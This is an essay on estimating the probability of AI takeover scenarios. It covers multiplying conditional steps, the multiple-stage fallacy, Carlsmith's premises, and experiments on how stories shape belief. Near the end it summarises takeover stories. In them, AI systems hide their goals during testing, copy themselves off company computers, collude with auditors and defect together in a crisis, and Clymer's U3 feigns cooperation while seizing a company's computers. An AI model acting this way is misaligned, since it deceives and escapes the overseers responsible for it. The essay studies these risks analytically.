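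Tetlock's exercise suggests that readers can also check their estimates by giving every alternative a probability and adding them up. A reader might give 40% to takeover, 50% to people staying in control, and 45% to AI progress stalling before the question arises, for a total of 135%. Dividing each number by 1.35 gives about 30%, 37% and 33%, which add up to 100%, but this assumes that the reader has overrated all three by the same proportion. If they have just read a long takeover scenario and only a sentence about the other two, 30% is probably still too high. It would be better to read or write an equally detailed account of each alternative first. *AI 2027* partly does this by having two endings, although both follow the same events until they split.

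It is uncertain how well these results apply to a text as long as *AI 2027*. Tversky and Kahneman typically added one fitting detail to a bare statement, whereas a long scenario adds hundreds, some of which readers may find absurd. The effect might grow with length, level off, or reverse once there are enough details to disagree with. Absorption in a story may also affect judgment separately, and a one-sentence scenario like the one about Poland can't produce it. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) examines how people change their minds about AI risk, but only in debates, where both sides can answer.

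In a direct test, researchers would randomly assign people to read a takeover scenario, an equally long scenario in which people stay in control, a short summary of either, or nothing. Everyone would then estimate the probability of takeover and of the particular events in the scenarios. Comparing the long versions with the summaries would show how the detail changes people's estimates, and comparing the two scenarios would show whether people simply judge whichever future they have just read about to be more likely. The researchers could check whether people's probabilities were consistent, but not whether they were accurate, because there is no known answer.

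## How to work out the probability of a many-step story

To judge how likely a long scenario is, a reader has to go through its steps and multiply their probabilities. The hard part is choosing the steps and estimating their probabilities, and mistakes there can make a story look far too likely or far too unlikely.

### Multiplying the steps

A short takeover scenario might have five steps. A company builds an AI system that can do the work of its best researchers. The system's goals differ from those its developers intended. It hides this during testing. It copies itself to computers the company does not control. People then fail to regain control. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of happening, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%. The story is therefore about five times as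 likely to fail at some step as to happen in full, though a reader who finds each step quite likely may think the whole story is quite likely too.

If the writer adds that the company is American (a 60% chance) and that the copying happens in 2029 (a 25% chance), the story's probability falls to 0.17 × 0.6 × 0.25, or about 2.5%, although neither detail affects whether people lose control.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, wanted people to feel each added detail as a burden. He thought that people average the plausibility of a story's parts, so that a likely part makes up for an unlikely one. His example was a prediction that President Reagan would support unwed mothers and cut support to local governments. The cut could go either way, so it is improbable by 1 bit, and the support for mothers is improbable by 4 bits (1 chance in 16). Adding these gives 5 bits, or 1 chance in 32 (about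 3%). Averaging them would wrongly give 2.5 bits, or about 18%.

Evidence for one part of a story is also not evidence for the rest. Yudkowsky once talked to someone fascinated by a theory that universes reproduce through black holes and have evolved to produce advanced civilizations that make black holes. A good argument that universes reproduce would not support the claims about black holes or civilizations. He recommended asking "How do we know this detail?" about every part. For example, a futurist who describes a war that begins when China rejects an arms control agreement should have some reason for choosing China.

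A commenter on the essay replied that writers of detailed scenarios usually mean that something similar will happen. *Frankenstein* has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, but it can still make a warning about reckless experiments easier to understand. The commenter added that some readers will mistake the details for the claim. Critics can make the same mistake if they treat the 2.5%, which is the probability of one particular story, as an objection to the general claim that AI systems will end up in control.

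### The multiple-stage fallacy

Suppose a political candidate has to win five elections in a row, and a commentator gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives about 3%. That would be correct for five coin tosses, but the election results all depend on how popular the candidate really is. Suppose the candidate is equally likely to be popular, with a 90% chance of winning each election, or unpopular, with a 10% chance. The probability of winning any one election is still 50%, but the probability of winning all five is 0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵, or about 30%.

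| Election | Chance before any votes | Chance given wins in all the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| All five | 3% | 30% |

A popular candidate is nine times as likely to win as an unpopular one, so after one win the odds that the candidate is popular are 9 to 1. The chance of winning the next election is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10%, or 82%. The commentator mistakenly kept using 50% after the candidate had started winning.

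Yudkowsky named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account, in which the main example is the statistician Nate Silver's list of six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages using the opinion of Trump he had held before anybody voted. Trump won the nomination, but this alone doesn't prove that Silver's estimate was too low, because improbable things sometimes happen.

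Yudkowsky gave two more reasons why such estimates come out too low. People forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage, and they avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look improbable by listing more stages. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, gives the example of a claim whose correct probability is 90%. If someone divides the claim into 24 parts and gives each a cautious-looking 95%, the product is 29%. Each part would need a probability of about 99.6% for the product to be 90%.

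The optimist in the dialogue uses this against the pessimist, who thinks that two dozen things will change between the time when developers can correct AI systems and the time when they cannot, and that people will not get them all right on the first try. Programs now paint pictures people enjoy, though someone could have argued in the same way that they never would, because they would have to learn hands, birds, composition, colour and much else. The optimist's explanation is that these problems were never independent. The optimist may be wrong about AI systems, but a pessimist needs some reason to think that the two dozen problems are independent.

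Assuming independence can also make people too confident that AI is safe. Suppose developers use ten safety techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out, if each technique fails exactly when the others do, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single technique.

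None of this is an objection to multiplication. A reader who replied to the dialogue made fun of the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the idea that the following equation is false:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability of a many-step story is the product of each step's probability given that the earlier steps happened, whether or not the steps are independent. According to one reader, the mistakes are treating optional steps as necessary and failing to imagine what one would have learned if the earlier steps had happened.

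Kaufman also defended the method after Yudkowsky criticized his estimate of the chance that cryonics, which preserves people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that businesses successfully use the same method to predict how many people will become customers. But a shop can count how many people who put something in their basket go on to pay, so its figures are already conditional. Nobody has such counts for cryonics or AI takeover. Kaufman accepted that it is hard to imagine having seen several surprising steps happen. He also admitted that the "other" reasons for failure in his first attempt had added up to 75%.

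### One story and the claim it illustrates

Many different stories can have the same ending. Suppose there are 20 ways AI systems could take control, no two of which can happen together, and each has a 2% chance. The chance of a takeover is then 40%, although each story is 98% likely to be false. If a critic proves that one of them is impossible, the chance only falls to 38/98, or about 39%.

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, makes an argument of this type. It claims that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform people because it could have many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. If that is correct, casting doubt on one advantage does little to weaken the argument. But a critic can question whether each one would be enough.

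A critic can also look for a step that many of the stories share. Suppose 15 of the 20 ways require an AI system to copy itself to other computers without anyone noticing, and the critic shows that somebody would notice. That leaves five ways with a total probability of 10%, and the chance of a takeover falls to 10/70, or about 14%.

The total of 40% also assumes that no two of the 20 ways can happen together. If they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 33%. If they were 20 descriptions of the same events, it would be 2%. Each 2% estimate also needs support, because people are reluctant to use extreme probabilities. This reluctance makes a long chain of necessary steps look too unlikely and a long list of alternatives look too likely. Someone who writes 2% for each way when 0.2% would be right gets a total of 40% instead of 4%.

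Listing ways an outcome could happen also tends to make people judge it more probable, so a list is more trustworthy if its writer has put as much effort into the ways the outcome could fail to happen.

One way to avoid gaps and overlaps is to divide the cases by asking questions. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, did this for futures in which AI leads to the death of all or almost all humans. They asked whether anyone intended the deaths and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. Unintended deaths make a fifth category. Every such future fits at least one category, but a future in which a state and an AI shared the intention would need a rule to avoid counting it twice. The division does not give the probability of each category.

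Preventing one kind of disaster can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of restricting the most capable AI models to governments and trusted parties. This might prevent some disasters, but it could increase the risk that a few people gain too much power. Preventing a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening may therefore reduce the total probability of disaster by less than 2 percentage points, or even raise it.

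### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the probability that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by 2070. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability of all premises so far |
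|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
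| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith regarded the answer of about 5% as a lower bound, because such a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. Low and high guesses for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

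The range is so wide because differences in the individual probabilities compound when they are multiplied. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a tenth of its value, so that 40% became 44%, would raise the answer from about 5% to about 8%.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought Carlsmith's 5% estimate was much too low, and partly blamed the division into steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares pointed out that someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will give each step something like 50%, which produces about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these numbers, so Soares worried that it came mostly from the multi-step format.

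Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by dividing the argument into only three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The answer was again about 5%. If Soares's explanation were right, fewer steps should have given a higher figure. But this isn't strong evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith chose the numbers to be consistent with his longer version and admitted that he had got used to thinking in six premises.

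Soares's figures suggest that how the argument is divided into premises matters less than the disagreement about AI. He gave the three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he did the same for the six premises he got 69%, and he took the difference as a sign that he had fallen for the fallacy himself. The longer list lowered his estimate by 8 points, while he and Carlsmith were 72 points apart. With Carlsmith's 65% for the first of the three premises and Soares's figures for the other two, the product is still 59%. They mainly disagreed about how hard it is to build systems that do not seek power, and about what would happen if people failed.

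The objection is more convincing when applied to particular steps. Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that a disaster costing a trillion dollars would grow into a permanent loss of human power, partly because people might respond to the warning. Soares thought that an AI system able to do so much damage could probably do far worse, and that people would fail to act on the warning anyway. He noted that the coronavirus pandemic had cost around 10 trillion dollars, and predicted that governments would still not stop research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling but cited Chernobyl as a smaller disaster that did provoke a reaction. He was already considering a stronger link between the two steps, and raising the 40% to 80% would double his answer to about 10%.

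Carlsmith thought arguments with many steps are not always bad. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, multiplying small probabilities is the right method. He thought a good argument should have as many steps as its claim needs, and that anything that influences several steps should be its own premise. In Trump's case, that premise would be that he was a really effective campaigner. The forecaster can then estimate the chance of success if that premise is true and if it is false, as in the example of the five elections.

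Soares also showed that the answer depends on which outcome someone describes as a chain of necessary steps. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. If these conditions have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Soares did not endorse these numbers, but they look as modest as Carlsmith's and lead to a much more pessimistic conclusion.

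Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions held. If they had a 30% chance of surviving in that case, their total chance would be 22.5% + 0.3 × 77.5%, or about 46%. He had made the same point about his own argument when he called 5% a lower bound. Anyone who divides either outcome into supposedly necessary steps has to check whether each step is necessary.

A clear advantage of dividing the argument is that people can disagree about a particular premise. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith reported that the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with very good records of prediction, to review his argument and give their own probabilities for its premises. A single overall number would not have shown where they disagreed with him.

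### A procedure for readers

A reader can begin by marking the steps that the conclusion needs. In the scenario where a company's AI system copies itself, people could lose control regardless of the company's nationality or the year, so the reader can ignore both details. The Alignment Forum's reference page, also called *Burdensome Details*, describes this as summing over the details one makes no claim about.

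The system also doesn't need to hide its goals, because a company might knowingly release an unreliable system to keep up with its competitors. If the reader drops that step, the probability of the next step has to cover both cases. Suppose the chance that the system copies itself is 70% if it has hidden its goals and 30% if it has not. The chance of hiding was 70%, so the overall chance of copying is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30%, or 58%. The remaining steps multiply to 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.58 × 0.7, or about 20%, compared with 17% for the story with the hidden goals and 2.5% for the story with every detail.

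For each remaining step, the reader should imagine that the earlier steps have happened and ask what else would then probably be true. For example, if the system has already copied itself without being stopped, its developers may be less careful than the reader assumed, and the chance that people fail to regain control may be higher than 70%.

The answer is the probability of a takeover by this route only, so the reader still has to add the probabilities of any other routes that do not overlap with it. The reader can then estimate the probability that people stay in control in the same way, using the steps that outcome would need, and check that the two totals add up to about 100%.

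## Experiments on what people believe after reading a story

A sentence about an invasion of Poland can make an event seem more probable, but it doesn't absorb readers the way a novel can. Psychologists have also given people whole stories and then asked what they believed about the real world. The main experiments used stories about a kidnapping and a murder rather than AI, so they provide only indirect evidence about how a film like *The Terminator* affects its audience.

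### False facts in a story

Several of these experiments used a story called "The Kidnapping", in which a radical political group seems to have kidnapped a student called Brad. The kidnapping turns out to be a hoax by his parents, his friends and an actor. The characters make claims about the world, some of them false, such as that most forms of mental illness are contagious or that brushing your teeth is bad for them.

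In *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts*, Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis (1997) gave students a story set either at their own university or at another one. Only the story set at the other university changed what the students believed. The researchers concluded that people have to make an effort to disbelieve fiction. Presumably the students made more of this effort when they knew the setting.

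If this is right, stories should have fairly little effect on what people believe about subjects they know well. But Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, repeated the work three times and could not reproduce the difference between the two settings, though they consistently found that readers became more willing to accept what the characters said.

Later experiments tested memory instead of agreement. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) had people read short stories containing correct and incorrect facts, then take a general knowledge test. People used both kinds of fact in their answers, and did so more often if they had read the stories more than once. They knew they were using the stories. But reading the stories also made them more likely to think they had known the answers before the experiment, even wrong answers that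 people who hadn't read the stories rarely gave.

*Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) describes an experiment in which people took a test, read stories with errors in them, and took another test. On the second test, they repeated errors from the stories on questions they had already answered correctly, including those they had been most confident about. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they had not.

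Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, tested ways to keep readers from picking up errors from stories. Warning readers that the stories contained errors made no difference. Neither did using easier stories, written for 12-year-olds instead of 18-year-olds, which should have left readers more attention for spotting errors. Asking readers to check for errors after every sentence reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. According to a summary by Dreyer (2013) on the website OnFiction, readers later repeated about 5% of the errors they had noticed. This suggests that their main problem was failing to notice errors, since they nearly always avoided repeating the ones they caught. Dreyer drew a stronger conclusion, that people seem to switch off their critical faculties when they read fiction.

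Estimating an AI scenario's probability step by step is similar to stopping after each sentence of a story to check it, which people don't normally do when they read a novel. This result is a reason to think that estimating this way protects readers better than just reminding themselves that the scenario is speculative.

Unlike researchers who experiment with AI stories, the researchers in these experiments knew which claims were true. They knew, for example, that mental illness is not contagious, so they could tell when a story had misled people and when it had taught them something correct. The results may not apply directly to a film's main ideas, though. Viewers of *The Terminator* know that Skynet is invented and may be on their guard. They are probably less guarded about what the film takes for granted, such as that a dangerous AI has a body and wants to survive, because these assumptions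 resemble the remarks that Brad's friends make in passing.

### Narrative transportation

Psychologists use the term "narrative transportation" for being absorbed in a story. In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) defined it as a combination of attention, mental images and feelings focused on the events of the story. They measured it by having readers rate 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", from 1 to 7, for a total score between 15 and 105.

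Their main story, "Murder at the Mall", came from a bestselling book by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland. In it, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl, Katie, to death while she is out with her older sister. When Green and Brock rewrote the story so that a clown blowing bubbles makes Katie giggle, the average score fell from 74 to 62, so the scale at least distinguishes a gripping story from a dull one.

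In three experiments with 97, 69 and 274 students, Green and Brock compared readers who scored above and below the middle on a measure of absorption in the story. The more absorbed readers thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary) in each experiment. Overall, they also thought the world less fair and were more in favour of restricting psychiatric patients, although the difference on psychiatric patients was not reliable in every experiment.

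None of these comparisons shows that absorption changed anybody's mind, because people who already feared violent strangers may have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students who had stated their beliefs five to nine weeks earlier, and found that those beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became. They also tried to change how absorbed readers were by giving them different instructions, but this failed in the second and third experiments. The best evidence that absorption is a cause comes from a fourth experiment, with 258 participants, in which instructions did reduce absorption and beliefs that fitted the story also became weaker.

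Green and Brock thought that absorbed readers argue with a story less. In their second experiment, they asked readers to circle anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers drew about 4 circles on average, and the less absorbed about 11. This fits the theory, but noticing things that seemed false could also have made it hard for readers to stay absorbed.

The most surprising result was that the story's label generally made no difference to how absorbed students were or what they believed afterwards. Some students read that the account of the murder came from a newspaper, others that it was a short story from a fiction magazine, and in the third experiment a further group read that it was a doctor's dream. They may have ignored the label, since about a third of the students in the third experiment could not correctly say afterwards whether the story was true. In the fourth experiment,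 Green and Brock made participants confirm the source before reading, and the label still generally had no effect.

If labels make so little difference, the distinction between a scenario like *AI 2027* and fiction like *The Terminator* may not matter much for how strongly each affects its readers, though it still matters a great deal for what readers should conclude.

"Murder at the Mall" is a true story, but it is very weak evidence about how often stabbings happen. A murder like Katie's would probably happen somewhere in a country as large as the United States whether malls were fairly safe or quite dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Readers who came away more afraid of malls may have been misled, even though the story is true.

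Other researchers have had mixed results with absorption. FORRT's *The effects of reading material on social and non-social cognition*, a replication database entry, records a failed attempt to confirm that literary fiction absorbs readers more than nonfiction does. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports a test of the same messages on a national sample of American adults, on state legislators and on people recruited online. The effects on absorption and on how much people argued back differed in size and direction between the three groups. A result from students in Ohio may therefore not apply to officials who read a scenario about AI.

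### What happens after two weeks

Most persuasion wears off, but Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, thought that the effects of fiction might grow stronger. Readers start out knowing that a claim came from a story, which gives them a reason to discount it. If they forget the source sooner than the claim, the claim will become more persuasive.

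The researchers moved "The Kidnapping" to the German city of Heidelberg, added a love story, and included 16 statements about the world, half of them false. Of the 81 participants, 58 read this story and 23 read an unrelated one. Half of the participants rated their agreement with the statements on a nine-point scale straight away, and the other half did so two weeks later. Readers of the story had shifted towards the false statements by 0.34 points immediately and by 0.61 points after two weeks, compared with the group that read the unrelated story. The true statements had no clear effect at either time.

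This is good evidence that the effect lasts. The evidence that it grows is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two figures come from different people, and the 0.27-point gap between them is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Appel and Richter's own test of growth was significant, but it used the shifts for both true and false statements, and part of the result came from a small rise in agreement with the true ones.

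They were also unsure why the effect would grow, and suggested reminding people of the source just before they answer, which should stop the growth if forgetting the source is the cause. *Memory of fictional information* (2023) proposes that memory mostly keeps fact and fiction apart, partly by keeping track of where information came from, which would explain why people mistake fiction for fact when they forget the source.

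The effect of delay matters here because people rarely make decisions about AI on the day they watch a film. Someone who saw a film about a rogue AI ten years ago may remember the idea that machines resist being switched off but not where it came from. This is a guess, because the longest delay in any of these experiments was two weeks.

### Changing a belief and making it more accurate

When researchers randomly assign people to read different stories, they can show that a story changed people's beliefs and estimate by how much. To show whether the change made those beliefs more accurate, they also need to know the right answer. Appel and Richter mention an experiment on car-jackings by Gibson and Zillmann, who compared descriptions of individual incidents with correct figures about what usually happens. Because they had these figures, they could tell that the descriptions gave people a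 distorted picture. The distortion was larger a week later.

There is no such figure for AI takeover. Suppose one group reads a story in which AI systems take control, and its average estimate of the chance of takeover rises from 10% to 15%. Another group reads an equally gripping story in which people stay in control, and its average estimate falls from 10% to 5%. Because the estimates moved in opposite directions from the same starting point, at least one story must have made its readers less accurate, and both did if the right answer is 10%. The results don't show which of these happened.

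Stories don't necessarily harm people's judgment. In Africa, Asia and Latin America, makers of radio and television dramas write plots to improve attitudes and behaviour around HIV, and Appel and Richter cite evidence that such programmes have large and lasting effects. The writers of these dramas can rely on medical research to decide what the audience should believe. Writers of AI stories have arguments and some early evidence, but no comparable body of knowledge about superintelligence.

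### Science fiction science

Experiments can also test a story's assumptions about people. In a takeover scenario, employees may follow a machine's orders or the public may trust it, and psychologists can study both behaviors without building a superintelligence. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) use the name "science fiction science" for experiments that place people in a simulated future and measure how they behave. They propose such experiments because a technology is easiest to control when it is new, which is also when people know least about its effects.

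The simulations range from a paragraph of text to a complete mock Mars base. In one study that Rahwan and colleagues describe, people worked for a robot boss and showed obedience to it. The robot blinked and moved its neck automatically, but experimenters watching through cameras secretly chose its words and other actions. In other studies, people played repeated games in which both sides gain by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. They cooperated less with cooperative machines than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

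The researchers' best-known work concerns driverless cars that cannot avoid an accident and must put somebody at risk. As citizens, people preferred cars that save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that protect their passengers. An online version, the Moral Machine, collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world. That many answers make the averages more precise, but they do not show that people would buy or vote as they said they would.

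Rahwan and colleagues are candid about this kind of problem. They list three main threats to validity, meaning reasons why results might not hold once the technology arrives:

- Participants may not behave as real users would. People often mispredict their own feelings even about familiar situations.
- The real technology may turn out differently. About 20 years ago, researchers asked people how comfortable they would be with nanotechnology that improves the mind, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction.
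- Society may change in the meantime. The COVID-19 pandemic, for instance, made people more willing to accept care robots.

More realistic simulations help only with the first of these. They may also add a problem if participants guess what future the experimenters have in mind and play along. When a simple simulation leaves a lot out, participants fill the gaps themselves, sometimes with science fiction they know, so an experiment on how people would treat a superintelligence could end up measuring what they remember of *The Terminator*.

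For these reasons, Rahwan and colleagues recommend studying technologies that already exist, at least as small prototypes, and moderate effects that appear quickly. For AI, they would study narrower uses, such as self-driving cars or machines that decide which patients to treat first, and they advise against designing experiments around the most ambitious, civilization-changing scenarios.

An AI takeover falls far outside these recommendations, but the method could still test individual steps of a takeover scenario. The robot boss experiment gives some evidence about whether people obey orders from machines, which may be one of those steps. It gives much weaker evidence about whether a whole company would do so for months, with careers and money at stake, and none about whether an AI system would want to give such orders.

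### Personalized stories about policy risks

For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI program that asks people about their lives and uses the answers to write the opening of a story in which a policy risk affects them personally. Each person then continues the story, and whenever they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

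They ran two experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not fit the hypotheses to the results. The first, with 1,007 participants, was about cuts to science funding. People wrote about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because the government had cut grants for training doctors. The second, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupts everyday life. Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read an expert-written story on the same issue, and the other used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

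Participants then rated how close the risk felt to their own lives and how strongly they supported policies against it. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| What the researchers measured | Compared with reading an expert's story | Compared with writing about something unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close the risk felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
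| Satellites: how close the risk felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellites: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.54 means the average person who wrote a personal story about satellites supported action more strongly than about 71% of those who read the expert's story. For science funding the figure is about 56%, slightly above the 50% expected if there were no effect.

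The program made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but clearly changed policy attitudes only on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science funding experiment, attitudes changed among participants who said they knew little about the subject, but hardly at all among the rest. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's views were. They also replaced the first experiment's two attitude questions with seven different ones in the second, which makes the results harder to compare.

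It is unclear which of the two topics AI risk resembles more. Like science funding, it receives a lot of news coverage, but many people may never have thought about how an AI system could affect their own work or family, just as they had not thought about satellites.

Absorption mattered less than Green and Brock's theory might suggest. The story's estimated effect on policy attitudes came mostly through readers feeling that the risk was relevant to their own lives, and almost none of it came through absorption without that feeling. But these estimates are correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the stories and not readers' reactions to them.

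Participants' comments show how detail can both help and hurt. The 14-month wait was among the things they most often praised and most often complained about. In the satellite experiment, the most common complaint was implausibility, and one participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Yet attitudes changed more in that experiment. Some participants became so involved in their own predicament that they lost sight of the policy. The program also once suggested phoning an aunt who had died.

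Ashkinaze and colleagues measured all outcomes immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the changes last. Their participants came from a single online platform, and the experiments do not show whether the personal details, the opening or the joint writing caused the changes. Both futures were bad. The main questions were about how close, important and worth spending money on the risk was, but not how probable it was. Someone could sensibly become more willing to pay for protection after realizing how much of daily life depends on satellites, without thinking an attack any more likely.

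The researchers acknowledged that someone could use such a program to make an invented risk feel close to a chosen audience. They thought people have some protection because they write the story themselves and can reject each suggestion. They also told participants the general topic beforehand. But whoever runs the program chooses the scenario and how strongly to steer the story, and could decide not to disclose the topic.

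## Writing step-by-step scenarios to test an argument

Writing a story can change the beliefs of the writer as well as the readers. Someone who thinks that AI systems will gain control of the economy can write down how this would happen, month by month, and see where they get stuck. If they cannot say who would take a given step, or why nobody would stop it, they have found a gap they would have missed if they had stated the argument only in general terms.

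### The vignettes project

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects stories of this kind and calls them vignettes. According to its *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), the group wanted to check whether abstract views about the future have plausible concrete examples, including claims that AI will cause human extinction and proposals for making it safe. The group also hoped to notice themes that recur across stories, and to make people's thinking about the future less biased by covering more of the possibilities.

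One person drafts a scenario, others point out which parts are unrealistic, and the writer keeps revising it until few objections remain. For an online workshop in June 2021, AI Impacts told participants that they didn't need literary talent or realistic views about the future, and that they could come just to criticize. Its examples of useful objections included asking whether the US government would really do nothing at a given point in the story, and why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

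Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped organize the workshop and later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) as a vignette for it. He described his method as writing a history of 2022, then assuming it had happened and writing a history of 2023, and so on. He did this partly because most authors work backwards from an ending, whereas real events run from past to future. Working forwards doesn't prevent bias, though, because a writer who expects a disaster can still choose whichever option leads towards it at each step.

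Kokotajlo also thought that serious discussion of the future was too abstract, and that trying to write a concrete example sometimes shows that a possibility is more or less plausible than the writer had thought. He quoted Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who wanted someone to give the size of the world economy in every year up to an intelligence explosion. Numbers like these expose contradictions. If AI systems do half of all paid work in a story but the economy is no bigger than before, the writer has to explain what happened to the extra output.

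Shlegeris added that he did not know how to write a consistent and plausible version of this except for an extremely fast change. A sudden takeover is probably easier to write because most of the world can stay as it is until the last few pages. A collection of vignettes may therefore contain more sudden takeovers than their probability warrants. AI Impacts acknowledged that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased set of futures to write about.

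### Christiano's and Clymer's stories

The AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote one of the stories that Kokotajlo had in mind, *What failure looks like* (2019). The story has two parts. Christiano thought AI would probably not cause a catastrophe the way it does in the stereotype, where a powerful and malicious machine takes its makers by surprise.

In the first part, AI systems become very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. A police system reduces reported crime partly by suppressing complaints, and companies' systems raise profits by manipulating customers. People gradually lose their influence over the future, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well as long as that is the best way to gain influence. Then, during a war or another crisis,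 many of them simultaneously stop behaving as people intended, and people cannot recover.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that no robot armies were involved. He cited a Vox article that had taken "influence" to mean the machines' skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that the word probably gave people the wrong idea, since control of the military was one of his central examples. Readers needed to know who controlled the weapons to judge whether people could recover.

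Richard Ngo questioned a step in the second part of the story. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would have a reason to prevent one. He compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which might be impossible to recover from but is unlikely to happen. Wei Dai replied that many military commanders had seized power without much coordination in China's Warlord Era. Ngo thought the answer depended on how powerful each system was. Systems as powerful as companies would find it difficult to cause a catastrophe together against opposition, while systems as powerful as countries would find it fairly easy. The original story didn't specify how powerful each system was.

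Later Ngo went back to the story for examples to quote and found it very vague. He could not tell whether the AI systems needed to control armies or only basic infrastructure, or how well they had to cooperate to keep people from dealing with them one at a time. He lowered his confidence in the scenario. He had apparently remembered the story as more specific than it was, though vagueness doesn't make a prediction false.

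Christiano's next story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), is more detailed. AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies. People can no longer follow their reasoning, so they judge the systems by results. When a factory colludes with its auditors, people audit the auditors, and so on until nobody understands the system of checks. Christiano ended by suggesting variations. For example, he thought the story would be much scarier if the change took much less than three years, and significantly less scary if it took much longer, because people would have time to solve the problems.

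Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, wrote *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a story in which an AI company uses a self-improvement loop to train a system called U3, which soon automates the company's research. Some people worry about U3's goals and their inability to read its internal reasoning, but the company is racing commercial and foreign rivals and largely ignores these concerns. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of the company's computers. Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, which includes a reading of the story, describes it as fictional yet plausible. A reader can ask whether a company would really ignore such concerns.

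### How to write a scenario that tests a claim

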